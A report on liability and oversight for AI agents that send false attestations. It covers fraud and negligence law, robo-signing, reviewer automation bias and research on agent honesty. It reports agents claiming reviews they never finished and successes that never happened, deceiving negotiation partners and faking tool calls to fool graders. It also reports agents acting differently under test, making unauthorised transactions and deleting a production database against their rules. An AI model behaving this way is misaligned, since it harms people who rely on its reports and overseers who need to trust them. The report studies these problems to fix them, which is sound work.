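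In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant thought and believed. A company is reckless if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims are false but submits them anyway. The builder that ignored two errors in March fits this description, but a builder that never considered the risk may not. The court did not decide whether an obvious risk is enough if the defendant failed to notice it. This gives companies a reason not to measure how often their agents are wrong, at least until measuring becomes so easy that not doing it looks deliberate.

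### Deploying an agent without checks

A court can avoid the search for a guilty mind by judging whether the person who let the agent send certificates unsupervised made a reasonable decision.

A classic American test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. If the service sends 300 certificates a year and the agent gets one in 200 wrong, it sends an average of 1.5 false certificates a year. If one false certificate in ten leads to a loss of $250,000, the expected loss is $37,500 a year. Having a person compare each certificate with the city's page might cost $20 a time, or $6,000 a year, so the service would be careless if it skipped the check. If the same agent were filing requests to book a meeting room, the expected loss would be less than the cost of checking, and nobody would expect a check.

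The test requires figures that many companies won't have, and a person who checks 300 nearly perfect certificates may stop looking closely. If the service takes every reasonable precaution and a false certificate still gets through, nobody has been negligent, and the lender bears the loss unless it can collect on its contract. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents generally if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders.

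### Strict liability

Strict liability would close the gap by making a defendant pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that the American rule on ultrahazardous activities already provides a basis for it, because advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) supports strict liability, arguing that it would move risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

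The analogy with explosives fits an agent that breaks into computer systems better than one that misreads a web page. A blaster can't make dynamite safe for the neighbours, but a $20 check would catch most false certificates. If developers had to pay for every false statement their models helped produce, they would also face the unlimited claims that worried Cardozo, and would charge careful users more to cover careless users' mistakes.

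On the other hand, the developer may be the only party with money, and it can make the model read inspection pages correctly. Still, for certificates, strict liability would be more sensible for the company that sells the service of sending them. That company knows who will receive them, can decide which ones need a check, and can buy insurance and charge for it. It can then bargain with the developer over who pays for the model's errors. The borrower's contract already works like this, so the change would give the lender a solvent defendant without extending the promise made in the certificate.

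### Banks that put the risk on customers

Some banks have used their contracts to shift the risk to customers. In November 2026 Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers that they are responsible for what third-party AI agents do with their accounts, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Citi's updated user agreement reportedly covers security failures too, so customers are responsible for what a hacker does after taking over their agent. This extra liability does not apply to customers who use Citi's own AI agents. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October.

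The banks have a fair complaint, since they didn't choose the customer's agent and can't inspect it. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi had already said it does not allow third-party agents to log in to customers' accounts. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. But because Citi exempts its own agents, a customer can bear none of the loss or all of it for the same mistake, depending on who supplied the software.

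The terms may not hold in every case. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, and they cannot waive that protection. The protection does not cover transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing them. That exclusion might cover the agent's own mistakes if a court was willing to treat software as such a person, but it is harder to apply it to a thief who hacked the agent.

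Terms like these only partly settle who answers for a false attestation. If an agent overstated its user's income in a loan application on the bank's website, the bank could treat the entry as the customer's own, but it would still have to prove what she knew to establish fraud. The terms would not affect a landlord or public agency that received a false statement from the same agent, because neither is a party to them.

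### Regulators and the two bills in Congress

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that AI agents are independent actors. At an event in Austin on 25 September, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses his remarks alongside an April incident in which a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent broke its written safety rules, but it used an access token it had found in the company's files.

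Ferguson's view rules out the defence that the tribunal saw in Air Canada's argument, but it doesn't make the developer liable. In a 2024 dissent about Rytr, an AI writing service, he argued that a provider is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knew or had reason to know that the customer would break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By his reasoning in these two cases, the document service would be in more trouble with the FTC for advertising its certificates as "verified" than for the error itself.

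California has put a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm. The European Union's AI Act likewise assigns accountability to specific companies in the supply chain, however autonomous the system is, according to CPI. Both approaches stop defendants from blaming the AI, but a fraud claim still requires proof of the defendant's knowledge.

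Two proposals in Congress would go further. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced it. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

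The "should have known" test deals with the missing-knowledge problem for developers, but only in cases of hacking. The agent in the inspection example read a public web page and sent an email it had permission to send, so the bill would not help the lender. The bill could matter if an agent lied to get into a system, for example by declaring that it was an authorised employee.

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October as a discussion draft, which invites comment before a formal bill, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties could sue developers more easily under the draft. The lender is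 such a third party, so the draft is the more promising of the two for false attestations. It would cover the lender only if "harm" includes a purely financial loss from relying on a statement, which Congress would need to make clear.

### Tracing a statement to its source

Every one of these claims depends on evidence about what happened between the city's web page and the lender's inbox. A court would want the following records:

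| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The certificate as sent, with the time and the sending account | What the builder told the lender |
| A copy of the city's page as the agent saw it | Whether the agent misread the page or the page was wrong |
| The builder's instructions, the service's settings and the model version | Which company's choices led to the error |
| Permissions and approvals, including what each approver saw | Who could have stopped the certificate |
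| Earlier errors, complaints and warnings | Whether anyone was reckless |
| The lender's payment rules and its own checks | Whether the lender relied on the certificate |

The copy of the city's page is easy to overlook. If the framing passes a second inspection in June, the page may show only "passed", and nobody could use it to prove that the May certificate was false. The agent's own account of what went wrong is a poor substitute for records made at the time. The agent at PocketOS wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, but investigators would learn more from the token's permissions and the cloud provider's log.

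The lender holds only the certificate and its own files. The service and the developer hold most of the other evidence, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing left when the builder fails in July. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but not for logs it deleted in June, before it had reason to expect one. A simple remedy would be to require services that send certificates to keep these records for as long as someone could sue over a certificate, and to presume that a service was careless if it can't produce them.

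## What a human signature adds when an agent did the work

The lender might not have lost its money if someone at the builder had been required to sign the framing certificate. Many institutions let an agent draft a document but require a person to sign it. The State Department applies this rule to visa applications, the US patent office to filings, and the Linux kernel project to patches. The rule assumes that the signer will check the document, that checking will find the errors, and that fear of blame will make the signer careful. If an error still gets through, at least a known person has to answer for it.

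In the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, one person signed documents that other people had prepared. This is the same arrangement without AI, so it is a good test of these assumptions.

### Four hundred documents a day

In many US states a lender has to sue before it can foreclose on a home. A judge can rule without a trial if somebody with personal knowledge of the loan swears in an affidavit to the default and the amount due. Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which collected payments on home loans. In June 2010 a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, questioned him under oath. According to the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day.

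Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits, and Stephan's team of 14 printed them and stamped his name on them. He checked the amounts owed against the company's computer records and looked at the due date and the borrower's name. He did not read the rest and did not know whether it was true. The affidavit in Bradbury's case stated that it came with a true copy of her loan note, but he never checked whether the exhibits were there. His staff took the signed pages to a notary without him.

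Stephan estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each foreclosure affidavit. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. Some of the 400 were other kinds of document, such as deeds, but in an eight-hour day he can't have averaged much more than a minute per document.

He read so little because the company had made his signature one step in a process that left him too little time to read. He testified that he was following company policy. He knew that judges relied on his affidavits, and his pay did not depend on how many he signed, so neither ignorance of the stakes nor greed explains his behavior.

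Other companies did much the same. ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal* quotes a Chase employee who admitted she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". According to a State of Connecticut summary, the major mortgage companies soon acknowledged that individuals had signed thousands of affidavits without reviewing them.

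Some robo-signers kept signing in bulk after they were exposed. In July 2011 Reuters identified at least six who had each signed thousands of mortgage assignments in recent months. They may have read these documents, but a New York judge had found several variations of one signer's two-letter signature.

The court in Bradbury's case penalized the plaintiff, the government-backed mortgage company Fannie Mae, rather than Stephan, who had signed the affidavit. According to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, the court found that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, dismissed the foreclosure and ordered the company to pay Bradbury's legal costs. Fannie Mae remained free to sue again. Stephan's signature did give Bradbury's lawyer someone to question, which brought the practice to light.

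In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* puts the relief for homeowners at $20 billion and the cash payments to governments at $5 billion. An independent monitor would oversee the companies, which faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or up to $5 million for some repeat violations.

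The settlement terms published by Bank of America kept the human signature but changed the conditions around it:

- Signers must have personal knowledge, which they may get by reviewing the company's records.
- They must have reasonable time to verify each document.
- The company may not pay incentives, such as bonuses for volume, that encourage undue haste.
- Only individuals may sign, and generally by hand.
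- At least every quarter, employees who don't prepare the documents must check a statistically valid sample against the underlying information.

The regulators evidently no longer trusted a signature alone, since they would not need the quarterly check if every signer had read every page.

### What reviewers catch

A signer who reads everything can still miss errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as badly with omissions as with factual mistakes.

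Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions led many radiologists to misjudge scans they could otherwise have rated correctly. The share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

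Twelve errors in 40 is far more than a good agent makes, but a lower error rate may make the reviewer's job harder. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the target cases when these made up 10% of the batch. An agent that is wrong once in a hundred times gives its reviewers even less practice at finding errors. Combining the individuals' votes in the study didn't help, because a majority vote fails when most voters miss the same case. So a second signature on a certificate is useful only if either signer alone can block the certificate.

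Some experts resist bad advice much better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or 7%, and corrected their own mistakes 29 times. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% somewhat understates the risk of being misled by wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right.

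These experts had also given their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a signer usually starts from the finished document. The experiment's procedure would be easy to copy for a certificate that depends on one fact. The builder's employee could look up the inspection result and enter it before seeing what the agent wrote, and the software could hold the certificate if the two answers differed.

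The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. If employees can approve a certificate with one click but have to write an explanation to reject it, they will approve many doubtful ones.

It is also unclear how much a person adds when the AI is good at the task. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A signer can add most by knowing something the agent doesn't. The builder's site manager had heard the inspector complain about the framing, so he would have stopped the certificate as soon as he saw it. An office clerk looking at the same web page as the agent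 might not have.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents provide the most data on approvals, because they can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands that came early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more other requests, a pattern security researchers call approval fatigue.

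Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. None of the testers' own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. But the stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, which gives an idea of how much a tired reviewer adds to an automatic check.

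Users seem more critical when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, and reject 39% of plans. Some of them have probably just changed their minds about what they want. Still, a person can read a plan and form an opinion on it, and agents present plans much less often than they request permission.

Many approval requests don't give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. A certificate marked "passed" has the same flaw unless the signer can see the city's page beside it.

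People are also poor judges of their own attention. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice when their oversight lapsed. A signer may therefore sincerely declare "I have reviewed this document" after only glancing at it.

### One day's certificates

In an invented example, an agent produces 400 certificates like the builder's every day and gets 1% of them wrong. An employee has one minute to review each, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total, and she catches a third of the errors. On average, she stops 1.3 of the four false certificates and signs the other 2.7. Her review raises the share of correct certificates from 99% to 99.3%. A lender who sees her signature probably assumes that she improved accuracy by more than that.

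She could instead spend ten minutes on each of 40 certificates, comparing every statement with its source. Assume she catches 90% of the errors in those 40.

| Method | Staff time per day | False certificates stopped | False certificates sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute on each of the 400 | 6 h 40 min | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Ten minutes on 40 chosen at random | 6 h 40 min | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Ten minutes on the 40 that software rates riskiest, if these include three of the four errors | 6 h 40 min | 2.7 | 1.3 |
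| Ten minutes on each of the 400 | 66 h 40 min | 3.6 | 0.4 |

A random sample is the worst way to stop false certificates, but it is a good way to measure how often the agent is wrong. After 20 working days she has checked 800 certificates and found about seven errors, which suggests an error rate of just under 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.8%. With the one-minute method she would find about 27 errors in 8,000 certificates, and her employer might conclude that the agent is three times as reliable as it is.

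Careful review also gives her time to find out why an error happened. Suppose half the errors have one cause, such as misreading the words "corrections required". She would find the first of these after about a week, and once somebody fixed the agent, about 1.8 false certificates a day would go out. That is fewer than with one-minute checks, unless the hurried reviewer also finds time to investigate. She should probably review mostly the riskiest certificates, plus a few random ones to learn what the software's ratings miss.

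If a false certificate can do serious damage, the company should hire ten reviewers and check every certificate. At the earlier figures of $20 per check and a $250,000 loss from one in ten false certificates, full review would cost $8,000 a day and prevent losses averaging $90,000. For routine notices that do little harm when wrong, checking a sample is enough.

A signature has to match the work the signer did. An employee who has examined 40 certificates can't honestly sign 400. She could sign one statement a day describing how she chose the 40 and what she found, and the other 360 should go out without any suggestion that a person reviewed them.

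### Blame without control

A signer who has one minute per certificate may get the blame for errors she had little chance of finding. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system she barely controlled fails, which protects the system at her expense.

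One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a key tank, and the instrument the operators relied on misled them. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. US aviation rules hold the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, however much of it is flown on autopilot.

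A company that puts an employee's name on 400 certificates a day can create the same situation. It chooses the agent and sets the pace, and when a certificate is false, it can blame the reviewer who missed the error. Stephan partly fits this description, since he did not set the volume and his name became attached to an industry's misconduct. But he could have read the affidavits or refused to sign them, a far easier choice than the one facing pilots with about four minutes to save a plane.

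Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. Naming a signer can also prevent errors. Like a doctor who could lose her licence, the signer has a reason to demand more time and to refuse to sign if she doesn't get it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which gives this argument some support.

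But fear of blame can only improve what the signer controls. She may read a page she would have skipped, but she can't find an error in one minute if finding it takes ten. A company that wants to rely on her signature should give her the sources, enough time and the power to refuse without penalty. If it insists on one minute per certificate, the manager who set that limit should sign for the process instead, as a medical director could for Utah's prescription renewals.

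### Other ways to sign

Companies could disclose the agent's role without waiting for a new law. The builder's certificate might read: "An AI agent prepared this from the city's website on 12 May. No employee has reviewed it." Lenders would then know to check the website themselves. Utah already requires a similar mark on AI-issued prescription renewals. But companies that disclose may lose business to those that don't, and the Linux kernel's disclosure tag failed largely because so few people used it. A lender could avoid this by requiring companies to state on its form who reviewed the certificate, with "nobody" as a possible answer, so that they could hide the agent's role only by lying.

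An institution can also sign in its own name, as American audit firms do and as companies in the European Union can with an electronic seal. This suits statements about the institution's own records, and it shows the relying party which organisation controls the agent. It does not suit affidavits, which the foreclosure settlement required individuals to sign.

*Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) presents a registration framework for agents as a way to close the accountability gap. The lender could use a register to find out which company operates the agent that sent a certificate, much as a number plate can be used to identify a car's owner. The register would not show how well the agent performs unless it also recorded test results or past errors.

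*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

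The certificate would let an injured party find the A-corp's human owners, who could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and his colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid damages that used up the A-corp's resources. They don't have to be conscious for this to work, but their goals must last long enough for a future penalty to matter, which may not be true of an agent that exists for ten minutes to fill in one certificate.

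One objection to letting an agent sign in its own name is that it has nothing to lose. An A-corp would partly meet this objection because it would have assets. But an owner could set one up with $500 and have it issue certificates that lenders rely on to pay out $400,000. A legislature would need to require insurance or a deposit in proportion to what people relying on the certificates could lose.

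## How truthfully agents report, and how they are trained to

In tests during 2026, agents often reported work that they had not done, even though their own work should be the easiest thing for them to report correctly. An agent usually has better evidence of what it did than anyone else, because it has a record of every file it opened and every form it sent. If people could rely on agents' reports of their own work, the landlord could accept "I sent this file at 10:02" without checking his server.

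### Claiming to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers did not break any tools or push the agents to lie, and each model could hold all the files in memory at once. They compared each agent's report with the log of what that agent had read.

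In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file unread. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line found only in that file. In its reports on those 774 runs, the agent admitted the gap in 152, didn't mention it in 213 and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. More than a third of all the reviews therefore ended in a statement that was false according to the agent's log. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that misled the reader, by silence or by a false claim, ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

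The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that the rest still needed checking.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or banned subagents. Agents required to use them covered more files, but when they still left a review incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

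These rates don't apply to every task. The researchers chose large, awkward collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Reading a company's contracts before a director certifies something about them is much like the tasks in the study, while filling in a two-page rental form gives an agent less to skip.

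### Refunds that never went through

Agents also sometimes report success when a task has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed at 1,730 of the tasks, and in 616 of those (more than a third of the failures, and 6% of all conversations) they told the customer that the job was done. One agent announced a refund of $686 although the database had no record of it.

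At the airline and the shop, agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures. At the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they did so in 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when the other party can check, but one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

Asking a second AI model to check the conversation helped little. In Advani's comparison of false and real successes, the best AI judge told them apart about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing sentences. A simple program that checked which words and phrases appeared did better, at 83%. Checking the database would show whether a success was real.

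Some agents promise things they have no means of doing. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four models that had no tool for setting reminders or doing anything else later. The models made an empty promise in 37.2% of responses, and in another 8.7% they claimed to have acted already, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". In 41.2% they said they couldn't do it, so they could answer honestly but often didn't.

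Difficult tasks may make the problem worse. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks. METR also documented agents making up accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly.

### What the developers measure

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, their reports on how they tested a model. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its answers, and GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, in 1.6%. On coding tasks that OpenAI picked to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra.

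Anthropic has reported a similar improvement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). Yet in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests covered different tasks, so both figures can be right. To find out how honestly an agent will report on building inspections, a company has to test it on that work.

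The June card also describes problems in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises its review of 886 sessions inside Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a safety lab that examined Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. According to the post, Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model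 look better or worse, or by how much.

### Mistakes, guesses and lies

An agent that reports "framing passed" may have misread the page (an honest error), never opened it (unsupported confidence), or read "corrections required" and written "passed" anyway (a knowing falsehood). The lender loses the same money each time, but the remedies differ. Better reading would fix the honest errors, and requiring a source for every entry would catch reports on pages the agent never opened. If agents lie knowingly, their explanations can't be trusted either.

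Comparing a report with the log can show that the report is false, but not why. Researchers can check whether a model is contradicting its own belief by asking it a question neutrally, then again under pressure to answer differently. The MASK benchmark tests for this kind of dishonesty. Claude Mythos Preview stayed honest in 95.4% of cases, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card.

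Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated over staffing and could get what they wanted more easily by misleading each other. Of 135 agents that pursued a particular assignment, 41 made false claims, and 20 of those had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But written reasoning is an incomplete record, so a missing admission is weak evidence of an innocent mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts.

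A third method is to change the agent's motive and see whether its statements change. When the agents in *Trilemma* had nothing to gain, they treated a 4 p.m. commitment as movable, which suggests that agents who presented it as fixed were making an excuse. In a similar test by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, but in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Random slips at the same rate would have produced false labels in about 34 of those 20,000 runs, unless the explanation also made the model more careful.

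Another 66 agents in *Trilemma* misled their counterparts without saying anything false. One tactic was to disclose that a colleague was badly unprepared for a task but call it a chance to grow and learn. Agents that did this often described their own behaviour as honest. A form with the question "Has the framing passed inspection?" and only the answers "yes", "no" and "not checked" gives agents less opportunity to do this than a free-text summary does.

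### What the published rules ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the Spec's chain of command, models follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The 2025 editions told models not to mislead users by stating falsehoods or deliberately withholding something important. For longer tasks, they also called for an agreed scope of autonomy, covering acceptable costs and side effects and when the model must stop for approval.

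Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models comes close to ruling out all lies, including white lies and false impressions created with true statements. It also holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, who is honest about what they did and didn't do, keeps to what they were authorised to do, and doesn't deceive outsiders on an employer's behalf. According to the constitution, pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay right before a destructive action that Claude can't undo.

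The rule about outsiders matters most for attestations, because the person relying on an attestation is usually not the agent's user. A rule against misleading users would not by itself protect the landlord, and it would not have stopped the false police tip.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models. It more often followed system prompts, the deployer's standing instructions, to assert things it knew to be false. The builder's document service writes such instructions. If the service told the agent to describe every inspection as passed, the lender would be protected only if the model refused.

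### How often agents ask first

OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, for instance before some purchases and messages. The company tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The results show how often agents did something they should not have done:

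| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any harmful outcome tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra, which had less room to improve. Even with the policy, Astra carried out an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 of these difficult cases. OpenAI groups the results by consequence and gives no separate figure for accepting a website's terms or submitting a form. Agents could get these steps wrong more easily than a purchase, because neither involves a payment and both may look like routine navigation.

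Asking permission is useful only if the agent waits for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra tried to ask permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated. Clearer limits reduced Astra's attacks on targets on the simulated internet from 60 of 499 runs, when its instructions did not mention internet access, to 2 of 500, when they more explicitly ruled it out.

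Agents also lose track of what they may do as they take on more tasks. OpenAI gave Dots a first task, several related ones and then a final task, and often changed the limits along the way without telling them. Dots overstepped in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. In a separate test, they adapted correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions. A tenant who no longer wants her agent to apply for flats should therefore tell it, rather than expect it to infer this from a lease in her inbox.

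### Rewarding an accurate report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may teach agents to overclaim if the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

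Suppose a grader reads only the final report. An agent earns 1 point for saying it completed the review, 0.5 for admitting it didn't, and nothing if the grader catches it lying. If the grader catches one lie in ten, lying earns 0.9 points on average. Admitting the review is incomplete scores higher only if the grader catches more than half of the lies.

A developer can avoid this by scoring the report separately from the work:

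1. The agent attempts the task and writes its report.
2. One grader scores the work by inspecting the files or the database, and ignores what the agent wrote about it.
3. Another grader compares the report with the log and scores only whether they match.
4. Training uses both scores, and an admission of unfinished work never lowers the first one.

In the same example, half-finished work now earns 0.5 whatever the agent says about it, and a report that the second grader accepts as accurate earns another point. An agent that admits the work is half-finished gets 1.5, while one that lies about it averages 1.4, even if the second grader still catches only one lie in ten. Finishing the job and reporting it accurately earns 2, so the agent still has a reason to do the work. The second grader should also mark down false admissions, or agents will learn to report gaps that don't exist.

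The log is essential because AI judges are easily misled by confident language. It also has to come from software the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents, expecting a grader to inspect their transcripts, tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Teaching an agent to leave a box empty

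After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. One possible reason is that the reviews were long but feasible, and a model that has learned to admit it can't do a task may not have learned to admit it stopped partway through one.

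For facts that an agent can look up, a developer can set the scoring so that the agent does worse by guessing than by leaving an entry blank. Suppose a correct entry scores 1 point, a blank scores 0 and a wrong entry scores −9. An agent that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, so it gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure.

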